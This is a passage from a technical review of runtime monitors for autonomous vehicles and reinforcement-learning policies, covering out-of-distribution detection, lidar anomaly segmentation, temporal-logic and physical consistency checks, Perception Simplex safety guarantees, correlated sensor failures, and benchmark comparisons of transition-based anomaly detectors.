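When Dario and colleagues corrupted the images with brightness changes, blur, fog and noise, the OOD monitor rejected far more of them. At the middle level of noise, the detector failed on 60% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these failures, but only by rejecting every image. In the thickest fog, the detector still handled 71% of images correctly, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. The OMS monitor missed most failures at the middle noise level. It caught failures on only 3.7% of images, out of the 60% on which the detector failed,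 perhaps because noise that disrupts the detector also disrupts the internal values that the monitor uses. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first and the OMS monitor on whatever passes.

### Finding unknown objects on the road

Road debris may occupy only a few pixels of an image, whereas weather affects all of it. Nekrasov and colleagues cite AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures showing that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014. Researchers test how well monitors detect such objects by having them assign an anomaly score to every pixel of a camera image or every point of a lidar scan.

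Average precision (AP) and FPR95 are two measures of a monitor's performance besides AUROC. AP is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a random score gets an AP equal to the share of points that are anomalous. FPR95 is the share of normal points a monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

Methods for detecting anomalies in camera images now score high. The widely used SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has two tracks. According to *SAFe* (2026), the first covers larger anomalies anywhere in the scene, and the second covers small obstacles on the road surface. On the first track, *LARAD* (2026) reports an AP of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 92.8% and 2.9% with a method that does not require retraining the network.

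These figures make detection look more reliable than it would be in a car. LARAD works on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so an FPR95 of 2.5% means about 26,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a typical image. The test sets are also small, and some are artificial. The first SegmentMeIfYouCan track has 100 test images taken from the web. For the Static part of Fishyscapes, another benchmark, researchers pasted objects into ordinary street scenes. *LARAD* has an AP of 98.0% on that part, but only 77.8% on the Lost & Found part, which has small real objects that researchers placed on roads. Other methods do better on those objects, including *OoDDINO* (2025) with 93.1%.

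Lidar is harder, because a small object may return only a handful of points. The main test is STU, the dataset Nekrasov and colleagues built with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. It has 70 labelled drives with anomalies, 68 of them staged. In the version of the validation set that Zhang and colleagues used, 87,499 of 194 million points are anomalous, or about one in 2,200. These are the validation results of several methods:

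| Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.2% | 79.8% |
| Largest logit | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Ensemble | 6.9% | 37.3% |
| LIDO (feature-based) | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| ReinSeg (LIDO with cameras added) | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 74.2% | 1.4% |

The ensemble predicted steering failures very well but does badly at detecting unusual lidar points. An important difference is the scale of what the monitor must detect. In the simulator, it had to detect when a whole scene became unusual, and each one-second window either preceded a failure or did not. In lidar, it has to rank a few dozen unusual points above about a hundred thousand normal ones. Many of the normal points are far away or at the edges of objects, where networks may disagree even when nothing is unusual.

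Li and colleagues get their much higher score by training the network on artificial anomalies. They take normal scans, raise random patches of road into irregular bumps and label the bumps as anomalous. They also correct for the fact that road points far outnumber points on objects such as bicycles, which biases the network's confidence. The bumps appear to matter most. Training with the bumps but without the correction still gave an AP of 58.7%, while replacing the bumps with the leftover unlabelled objects in the original data gave only 2.1%. Since the test objects also stick up from the road, these results are weaker evidence about other kinds of anomalies, such as an overturned lorry.

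On STU's hidden test set, their AP dropped from 74.2% to 61.3%, compared with 5.2% for the ensemble. Grouping the flagged points into objects recovered only 26% of the objects in that set. The largest-logit monitor recovered the same share but produced many more false objects.

Later methods score higher on the validation set. Jiang and colleagues combine feature reconstruction with the Mahalanobis distance and evidence from earlier scans, and report an AP of 85.1%. They list 89.0% for a competing method called COVAL. Li and colleagues' result dropped 13 points on the hidden test set, which suggests that such validation scores are optimistic. Jiang and colleagues also found that reconstruction and a classifier-based monitor each detect objects that the other misses entirely, which is an argument for running both.

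ReinSeg improves on LIDO by 8 points of AP, but only about 2 of those points come from the camera images it adds. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining the lidar part accounted for 2.5 points, and that a version with learned constants in place of the images gained another 3.5. ReinSeg is fast enough, at 21.8 scans a second on a powerful graphics card, but it raises too many false alarms. To catch 95% of the anomalous points, it flags 20.55 million normal ones over 1,960 scans, or roughly 10,500 wrong points per scan for about 42 right ones, despite an AUROC of 97.2%. The comparison in the paper also omits a stronger result by Li and colleagues, though even their FPR95 would mean some 1,400 wrong points per scan on a set of that size.

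STU contains only clear daytime driving. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 scenes with lidar and six cameras, including night, rain and snow. They conclude that unknown objects remain a major challenge for current systems. They also found large gaps between how well a network labels known objects and how well it detects unknown ones, so a good score on the first task does not guarantee a good score on the second. Evidence on bad weather is still limited, since the snow portion of the test set has only 352 frames from two drives.

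## Checking predictions against physics, time and other sensors

A monitor can also test whether an output is plausible, which can catch mistakes even when the network is confident. For example, a pedestrian on an open road cannot vanish in a tenth of a second, and if a camera network reports a lorry 20 m ahead, a lidar should receive echoes from it. These checks compare the output with another source, such as an earlier frame or a second sensor, and fail when that source is also wrong.

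### Consistency over time

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) review four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the perception system changed its classification of a pedestrian and then disregarded them. In the other three, the system did not detect the obstacle. A check on the sequence of outputs could flag the Tempe pattern, but it cannot detect an obstacle that never appears in those outputs.

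The simplest such check is for flicker, where an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alarm when this happens. Another monitor learns from data how the label on a bounding box normally changes over time and how large boxes usually are at each place in the image.

Brief errors are often harmless, so a monitor may wait for several alarms in a row. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulation study, found that the danger of a perception error depended on how long it lasted. But waiting can make a monitor miss more errors. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a monitor for a vision-language-action model, a large network that outputs driving actions based on camera images and instructions in words. The monitor flags plans that contradict the model's written reasoning. Requiring two consecutive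 flags raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60, and requiring three cut recall to 0.44.

Monitoring over time does not always help much. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) predicted missed objects from the internal values of a lidar detector. Using a short sequence of frames instead of one raised AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. At a threshold that catches 95% of the failures, the false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 76%, still far too high to act on.

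### A temporal-logic rule, frame by frame

Engineers can write consistency rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "within two frames" to ordinary logic. *PerceMon* (2021) describes a monitor that evaluates such rules during operation. Its rules can refer to every object in a frame, along with the object's class, confidence and bounding box. One possible rule is

□ ∀o [ (ped(o) ∧ conf(o) > 0.8) → ◇₍₁,₂₎ ped(o) ].

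Here □ means "at every frame", ∀o means "for every object o", and ◇₍₁,₂₎ means "in at least one of the next two frames". The rule therefore requires that any object the detector confidently labels a pedestrian appears as a pedestrian again within two frames. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and the detector gives this invented output for object 7:

| Frame | Output for object 7 | Does the rule hold at this frame? |
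|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian, 0.91 | Yes, because it appears again in frame 2 |
| 2 | Pedestrian, 0.88 | Yes, because it is absent from frame 3 but back in frame 4 |
| 3 | None | Yes, because there is no pedestrian to check |
| 4 | Pedestrian, 0.84 | No, because it is absent from frames 5 and 6 |
| 5 | None | Yes, because there is no pedestrian to check |
| 6 | None | Yes, because there is no pedestrian to check |

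The monitor raises no alarm for the one-frame gap at frame 3. It cannot evaluate frame 4 until frame 6 arrives, so the alarm comes 0.2 s after the last detection. A car at 30 m/s travels 6 m in that time.

The rule also depends on the tracker, the software that decides which detections belong to the same object. If the tracker had labelled the returning pedestrian in frame 4 as object 8, the rule would have failed at frame 2 and produced a false alarm. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which presents a richer logic for checking recorded data, assumes that the tracker assigns identifiers correctly. A pedestrian who walks behind a van also breaks the rule, so a practical version needs an exception for hidden objects. The rule raises no alarm for a pedestrian whom the detector never reports.

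### Physical limits and maps

Physics gives a monitor limits that do not depend on training data. If a tracked pedestrian moves 4 m between frames a tenth of a second apart, the implied speed is 40 m/s, so either a position or the identifier is wrong. A map supplies similar constraints, since a car should not be inside a building. Map rules need more care, because roadworks make maps out of date and cars sometimes mount the pavement. A monitor that deletes implausible objects could therefore remove one that the vehicle has to avoid.

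A monitor can also check whether the vehicle moves as commanded. In *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*, Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the next camera frame from recent frames and a steering command. The monitor predicts a frame for each of 15 possible commands and finds the command whose prediction best matches the real next frame. If that command differs greatly from the one the controller sent, the vehicle is probably not responding properly, perhaps because the road is slippery. They tested this on a small indoor vehicle, with a human driver overriding the controller to make it turn late or early. They show examples of successful detection but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

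### Changing the input in a known way

Engineers often know how the steering angle should change when an image changes, even if they don't know the exact angle for every image. If they mirror a picture of a road, a lane-keeping network should steer by the same amount in the other direction. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, turned these relations into a runtime monitor, MarMot. It transforms each camera image, runs the driving network a second time on the result, and compares the two outputs. For a mirrored image, with steering angle s on the original and s′ on the copy, the score is

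u = |−s − s′|.

If the network steers 8° right on the original and 3° left on the copy, the score is 5°. MarMot's other four transformations reduce brightness, increase contrast, add noise or blur the image, and should leave the steering angle almost unchanged. The monitor then adds the last ten scores, giving the most recent the greatest weight, so a steady error counts 2.9 times as much as a one-frame spike of the same size. Ayerdi and colleagues set the rover's alarm threshold 10% above the highest score in seven normal laps.

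Researchers tested MarMot on recordings from the Udacity simulator and from a small rover following a taped lane at up to 0.4 m/s. External anomalies included bad weather in the simulator and filters that corrupted the rover's images. Internal anomalies were networks deliberately damaged during training, for instance with wrong labels. The table gives the share of recorded failures that each monitor caught, separately for the rover's two circuits.

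| Monitor | Rover, filtered images | Rover, damaged networks | Simulator, bad weather | Simulator, damaged networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 35% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 54% | 43% |
| MarMot, increased contrast | 6% / 4% | 77% / 77% | 17% | 88% |
| SelfOracle, usual version | 9% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 31% / 37% | 53% / 33% | 26% | 22% |

The abstract gives MarMot's best results: it detected up to 65% of external and 100% of internal anomalies on the rover, and 54% and 88% in the simulator. The two simulator figures come from different transformations, and an engineer would not know beforehand which to choose. Both transformations had a 20% false-alarm rate in the simulator. The 65% applies to one circuit, where mirroring also raised false alarms on about 10% of normal laps. When Ayerdi and colleagues physically changed the rover's surroundings,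 for example by covering a lane line, mirroring caught 44% of failures on one circuit and 56% on the other, but with only nine recordings per circuit.

MarMot's clearest advantage is in detecting damaged networks. On the rover, mirroring caught all of them, while SelfOracle, which only checks whether it can reconstruct the image, caught none. Mirroring did about as well when Ayerdi and colleagues required the alarm four seconds before the rover left the track. With filtered images, all the monitors did much worse if the alarm had to come even one or two seconds ahead.

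The monitor is worse at separating harmful anomalies from harmless ones. On the first circuit, mirroring raised alarms in 50% of recordings in which the rover completed its lap despite a milder filter, compared with 35% of those in which it left the track. The monitor had only about seven seconds to react in the harmful recordings, which may explain part of the difference.

A network can also satisfy the mirror relation while being wrong. For example, one that steers straight ahead into every bend outputs 0° for both images and gets a perfect score. The relation only applies to symmetrical tasks, so it would not work for overtaking where the law allows passing on only one side.

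The ensemble did much worse here than in the comparison by Grewal and colleagues. For damaged networks, one likely reason is that Ayerdi and colleagues trained all ten members with the same kind of damage as the monitored network.

### A geometric check on a learned detector

A second sensor gives a monitor evidence that does not come from the same image. Ferreira and colleagues describe a check by Rabiee and Biswas that looks for inconsistencies between a plan made from a stereo camera and one made from a supervisory sensor. When two sensors disagree, however, the monitor still has to determine which is reliable. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that fusing camera, lidar and radar data can hide a degraded sensor without identifying it.

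Perception Simplex, a design by Bansal and colleagues, applies the Simplex pattern of a trusted backup to perception. The design specifies in advance that the final decision comes from a simple lidar algorithm whose limits engineers can calculate. This algorithm only has to detect whether something is in the way, so it does not classify objects.

A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, which produce a column of points in each direction that runs out along the road and up anything standing on it. The Depth Clustering algorithm treats the lowest point in each column as ground and computes the slope from each point to the next. Where the slope changes by more than 10°, it marks that point and those above it as an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues derive the conditions under which this step must detect an obstacle and simplify them to y ≥ kx + b, where y is the obstacle's height, x is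 its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar's height and beam angles and on the algorithm's settings.

If the lidar layer finds an obstacle that the learned detector has not reported, and the car could hit it before stopping, the car brakes. This is guaranteed to prevent a collision only up to a certain speed. For a maximum braking rate a, a worst-case computing delay L and a guaranteed detection distance D, less any safety margin, the limit is

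v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

This is the earlier stopping-distance formula solved for speed. In the paper's simulation, with a = 7.5 m/s², L = 0.01 s and an obstacle 0.75 m high, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This speed limit implies a D of about 21 m. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, but its beams spread too far apart beyond D to guarantee detecting an obstacle that low. The assumed delay is optimistic, since the worst measured times for the lidar layer's two stages add up to 0.048 s, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

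In 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stopped vehicle, which was deleted from the learned detector's output in a third of the runs. Below the speed limit, runs with this fault had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked from the first moment. More of the cars crashed above the limit.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. It passed the automatic test on 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two. This is good evidence for clear weather, though it depends on their own judgement of those 163 cases, and many of the labels show the same object in successive frames.

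The guarantee covers one fault, a failure to detect an obstacle that is stationary or moving away. It does not cover:

- wrong classes, wrong predictions of movement or a badly chosen path
- obstacles approaching the car or crossing its path
- obstacles too low or narrow for the beams, or with surfaces that absorb or deflect them
- faults in the lidar or the brakes

If a deer jumps out and the learned detector misses it, the lidar layer brakes, which may at least soften the impact. Once the detector reports the deer, the lidar layer releases the brakes even if the car will hit it, because swerving or braking might cause a worse collision and the lidar layer cannot assess that risk.

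The design also brakes too often. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle that the learned driver did not detect in the lane next to the car's. The learned driver alone completed all ten runs, but Perception Simplex completed only one because it treated the obstacle as a threat. Their new design lets the lidar layer use the lane markings that the learned system detects, so it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the throttle for those in the next lane. It completed seven of the ten runs, also without collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned driver alone crashed every time, while both Simplex designs stopped every time.

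Using learned outputs in a trusted layer normally undermines the guarantee. According to a proof in the 2026 paper, the guarantee still holds if lane detection is correct and neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. In the experiment, however, lane and obstacle detections came from one network using the same camera and lidar data, so a single bad input could corrupt both. This case was not tested, because faults were injected by replaying driving commands and lane detection was assumed to work.

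### When redundant checks fail together

If two detectors each miss an obstacle with probability p, and their failures are independent, both miss it with probability p². Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that with a correlation ρ between the failures, the probability is approximately

ρp + p².

The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the detectors always fail together. If each detector fails in 1 of 1,000 cases (p = 0.001), independent detectors both fail once in a million cases. A correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 11 times as frequent. At 0.6, both fail about once in 1,700 cases, so the second detector catches only 40% of the first one's misses.

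Correlations that high are realistic for similar networks. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs, and measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the networks' design or starting weights made almost no difference. Training them on separate examples lowered the correlation somewhat, from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters. The correlation was close to 1 on the images where the networks were most confident, which is where shared errors are hardest to notice. These are toy tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to driving, but the results are a strong reason not to assume independence.

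Bad weather can correlate the errors of sensors that otherwise fail independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of obstacles in clear air and 20% in fog, and 2% of driving is in fog. Suppose also that their misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses about 0.5% of obstacles overall. Squaring that rate, as if the misses were independent across all weather, gives a joint miss rate of about 1 in 40,000. The true rate is 0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.2², or about 1 in 1,250, and nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog.

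*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defends the assumption that different sensors' errors are approximately independent, arguing that fog makes a camera miss objects but makes a lidar report ghosts, which are reflections from particles in the air. This is partly right, but fog also weakens the lidar's beams. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that lidar range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. A 100 m range would fall to 10 m in haze, reducing the guaranteed safe speed to about 12 m/s, and to 1 m in dense fog. The lowest beam in their simulation meets the road 3.9 m away, so in dense fog the algorithm would have no ground point to start from and the guarantee would no longer apply.

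Designers therefore look for sensors with different weaknesses. Radar works well in fog, but metal objects that do not affect a camera can cause it to make errors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends keeping the sensors in separate channels so that, for example, the car can still drive safely on radar and lidar when mud covers the camera. Combining all the data in one model of the surroundings provides overlapping views but not independence. Using a geometric algorithm alongside a learned one, as Perception Simplex does, also avoids a shared training set. Even with these measures, the vehicle still has to detect fog and slow down or stop. In the invented example, staying out of fog would reduce joint misses to one in a million.

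Engineers can also test shared causes of failure directly. Possenti and colleagues released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, and their classification includes faults that interact. Proving that the remaining correlation is low enough is much harder. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, testing a perception system directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between their errors would raise it to 37 billion. Showing that the subsystems are independent enough to use the smaller number would take about as much data as the direct test.

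## Detecting anomalies in reinforcement-learning policies

A policy trained by reinforcement learning partly determines its own inputs, because each action affects the next observation. A robot that turns left observes different surroundings than if it had gone straight, and that observation determines its next action. A monitor that judges each input separately can therefore miss faults. For example, a robot with a stuck motor may pass only through ordinary positions and speeds even though it responds abnormally to its commands.

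Monitors for such policies therefore often judge the transition (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which is the current state, the action taken, and the next state. The monitor by Patel and colleagues used the same relation to check which steering command best explained the next camera frame. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, such as sensor noise, which change only what the policy observes, from semantic anomalies, such as a change in gravity, which change how the surroundings respond to an action. Both kinds can produce transitions that were rare in training.

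### Scoring a transition

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a study from November 2026, recommend a simple monitor called ACTI-Forward. It uses one small network f, trained on normal episodes of the finished policy to predict how the state will change after an action. The prediction error is

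eₜ = (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ) − f(sₜ, aₜ).

The monitor treats normal errors as Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. For a state with k variables, the negative log-likelihood of a transition is then

nₜ = ½ eₜᵀ Σ⁻¹ eₜ + ½ log((2π)ᵏ det Σ).

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, here applied to prediction errors. A large nₜ means that the model considered the transition unlikely, but it may also mean that this part of the task is hard to predict, as when a walking robot's foot hits the ground. The monitor therefore compares nₜ with its mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same time step in other normal episodes:

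zₜ = |nₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t).

The monitor takes the absolute value because a fault can also make transitions unusually easy to predict, for instance when a robot stops moving. It then averages the last 20 values of zₜ and raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold.

Suppose a delivery robot's speed averages 1.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. At each step the policy commands it to speed up or slow down by 0.1 m/s, depending on the people around it. The model's errors normally have a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. After the first row of this invented example, the motor sticks on "speed up":

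| Speed before | Command | Predicted next speed | Actual next speed | Error | zₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 m/s | Speed up | 1.00 m/s | 1.01 m/s | 0.01 m/s | 0.5 |
| 1.01 m/s | Slow down | 0.91 m/s | 1.11 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 70 |
| 1.11 m/s | Slow down | 1.01 m/s | 1.20 m/s | 0.19 m/s | 63 |

The speeds and changes in speed in the table are all ordinary, since the robot often speeds up by 0.1 m/s, and only their combination with the command is abnormal. The first faulty step raises the 20-step average of zₜ from its normal level of about 0.7 to about 4.

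Smoothing matters more for weak faults. If the motor delivers only 70% of each commanded change, the typical error is 0.03 m/s. About one normal step in seven has an error at least that large, so no single step is good evidence of a fault. But the 20-step average settles near 1.9, well above the normal 0.7.

### Ensembles, time-series features and a claimed guarantee

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built benchmarks with changed dynamics and tested a monitor that scores a network's errors in predicting future states from past ones. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three uncertainty methods and found that ensembles did best.

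PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, combines the two ideas. It comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). Each network in the ensemble outputs a probability distribution over the next state, and the monitor draws several samples ŝ from each. Its score is the squared distance from the real next state to the closest sample:

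zₜ = min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝ‖².

The score stays low when an action has several normal outcomes, as long as one sample is close to the actual outcome. An ordinary ensemble monitor, by contrast, never compares its predictions with what happened.

Nasvytis and colleagues argue that one-step errors detect persistent faults poorly. Dust on a lens, for example, biases a whole series of readings, but each reading may be only slightly wrong. Their monitor, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes many statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes these to an isolation forest, a set of random trees that repeatedly split the training data. Unusual points need fewer splits to separate from the rest, so a short path through the trees gives a high anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores over all state variables.

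A variant called DEXTER+C accumulates the scores Aₜ over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā),

where Ā is the average score in normal operation. A long run of slightly high scores eventually crosses the threshold, which Nasvytis and colleagues set so that about 1% of normal episodes would raise an alarm.

In tests by Nasvytis and colleagues, the sensors were noisy from the start, and partway through each episode the noise became correlated across time steps. PEDM did little better than chance when this noise affected the observations, with an average AUROC of 0.59, and DEXTER beat it in 17 of 18 settings. PEDM did better on sudden, strong faults. With severe noise on the actions of Cart-Pole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 and DEXTER 0.55. With minor noise, PEDM had 0.66 and DEXTER 0.75. The researchers suggest running both detectors, which seems sensible because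 they fail on different kinds of faults.

DEXTER is slow, however. It computes 794 features for each state variable, according to *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), which replaces them with two: the mean of the window and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones. This reduced computation about 600-fold and raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average, so most of the original features were probably unnecessary.

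In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) train five conditional variational autoencoders to reconstruct the next state given the current one. They leave out the action because the policy determines it. They set the threshold at the δ-quantile of the reconstruction errors from normal transitions, and the monitor raises an alarm if all five networks have errors at or above it. They claim that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ for detecting anomalies.

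The guaranteed detection rate does not follow from the calibration that Prashant and colleagues describe. Conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out normal runs, can bound how often normal transitions cross the threshold. Prashant and colleagues calibrated only on normal transitions, so they cannot bound how often anomalies cross it without assuming how high anomalies score. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is at the 5th percentile of normal errors, so at least 75% of normal transitions would raise a false alarm, even though all five networks have to agree. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

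The method does better at ranking transitions. On four simulated tasks with altered physics or actions, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. But DEXTER detected randomly disturbed actions best in three of the four tasks.

### Predicting violations from the policy's value estimates

Some of the changes a transition monitor detects are harmless. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts safety violations directly. It applies to policies trained by Q-learning, which estimate a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each available action a in state s. The Q-value is the expected total future reward after taking that action. SMARLA uses these estimates instead of the raw state, so it works for any type of sensor input.

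The monitor divides each Q-value by a constant d and rounds up. States whose results match for every action become one abstract state. If d is 5, a state with Q-values of 12 and 9 becomes (3, 2), and so does a state with values of 14 and 7. In a simulated highway task, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 abstract ones.

SMARLA then records which abstract states the current episode has visited. A random forest estimates the probability of a violation from this record. The forest is a set of decision trees trained on earlier episodes labelled safe or unsafe, and the spread of the trees' estimates gives a 95% confidence interval. The monitor raises an alarm when the top of the interval reaches 50%. Using the top of the interval brings earlier alarms but also more false ones.

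Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 episodes of each of three simulated tasks. A violation occurs when the cart leaves its track in Cart-Pole, when the car crosses the left edge of a valley in Mountain-Car, and when the car hits another vehicle in highway driving.

| Task | Violations | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
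| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Highway driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3 |

The monitor did excellently on the two toy problems but much worse on the one that resembles driving, where it missed about a third of the collisions and raised some alarms only one step ahead. Even if it had caught all 59 collisions, 44% of its alarms would have been false. Counting how often each abstract state occurred, rather than just whether it did, improved predictions late in an episode but raised false alarms to 67.

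SMARLA also needs examples of failure, which engineers can collect in a simulator but not on a road. Its training data for the highway task included 222 unsafe episodes. The method assumes that new violations will follow patterns of Q-values like those in training, and it ignores abstract states it has not seen before. A transition monitor needs only normal data, so it is more likely to detect faults that nobody anticipated. SMARLA handles only policies that choose from a fixed list of actions. It also leaves the response to another part of the system, whereas a shield blocks unsafe actions itself.

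### Scores that drift during normal episodes

Researchers commonly test these monitors by introducing a fault partway through an episode and checking whether scores are higher afterwards than before. Nasvytis and colleagues labelled their data this way. The comparison assumes that scores would have stayed level without the fault.

The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. The test task was LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The craft's motion changes as it descends and touches down, so a monitor's score may rise even when nothing is wrong. If a fault starts a third of the way through the episode, nearly any rising score will appear to detect it.

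Their remedy is matched-time evaluation. For each faulty episode, they run a fault-free episode with the same random seed and compare the two scores at the same time step, so a rise that appears in both episodes no longer counts as detection.

One of the eight monitors in the benchmark measured Lyapunov divergence, which is how fast trajectories that begin close together move apart. Its AUROC was 0.90 under the usual comparison but 0.54, barely above chance, under the matched one. PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Mittag and colleagues also labelled the later part of clean episodes as anomalous. On these false labels, the Lyapunov monitor had an AUROC of 0.81, and PEDM and four others had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. A monitor based on estimated density had an AUROC of 0.38 because its anomaly scores tended to fall during an episode, which would hide a real fault.

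The July benchmark also shows that AUROC is a poor guide to when a monitor will raise an alarm. PEDM had the best AUROC of the eight monitors, but it took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in the held-out normal data, and most anomalous transitions scored below it. For one fault, which altered the craft's motion only when the main engine fired, PEDM had the best AUROC (0.64) but never raised an alarm.

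### The November 2026 comparison

The November study applied matched-time evaluation to fifteen monitors in six simulated environments: LunarLander, a swinging two-part arm, three legged robots, and a small version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies for each environment and fitted every monitor separately to each policy. They treated the policy rather than the episode as the unit of evidence, because episodes from one policy reflect the same learned behavior. They set each fault's strength by its measured effect on the trajectory, before seeing any monitor's results.

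The new monitor was ACTI, which adds a second network to the forward model described earlier. This reverse model starts from the state after the action and predicts the change back to the state before it. ACTI's raw score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods,

iₜ = log q_f(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log q_r(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ),

where q_f comes from the forward model and q_r from the reverse one. The idea, which came from the physics of irreversible processes, was that some transitions are simply hard to predict in either direction. Subtracting would cancel that shared difficulty and leave only what is abnormal. ACTI then calibrates and smooths the difference in the same way as ACTI-Forward.

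The table shows results for eight of the fifteen monitors. The false-positive rate is again measured at 95% recall, and the delay is the average number of steps from the start of the fault to an alarm.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay | Time per transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 steps | 1.7 µs |
| ACTI without the action | 0.949 | 15% | 18 steps | 1.7 µs |
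| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 steps | 222 µs |
| Error of one forward model | 0.911 | 24% | 12 steps | 0.6 µs |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 steps | 18,439 µs |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27 steps | 2.9 µs |
| Mahalanobis distance of the state | 0.827 | 39% | 53 steps | 0.04 µs |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 83% | 225 steps | 15 µs |

ACTI had the highest AUROC of the fifteen monitors, with a 95% interval of 0.953 to 0.963. Its lead was largest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. But the study found no evidence that the reverse model helped. ACTI-Forward, tested as a control outside the fifteen, had an AUROC 0.002 higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. It was also about two steps faster and significantly better on a measure of precision. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward over ACTI, the monitor they set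 out to test. They suggest that calibration by time step had already removed the shared difficulty, and that the two models' errors may be too closely related for the reverse model to add much.

The gains came from simpler changes. At the middle fault strength, smoothing over 20 steps raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but added four steps of delay. Calibrating by time step instead of over the whole episode raised AUROC by 0.009 and triggered alarms 16 steps earlier. Including the action added 0.010, less than the stuck-motor example would suggest. The robot in that example could speed up or slow down at any given speed, whereas the tested policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the state already contained most of the information the action would have added.

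These figures also suggest that ACTI's lead over PEDM may not come from a better model. The lead is 0.041, about what smoothing contributes, and PEDM scores one transition at a time. PEDM with the same smoothing and calibration might do about as well, though it would still be slower. The ensemble seems to add little, since a single forward model came within 0.006 of it.

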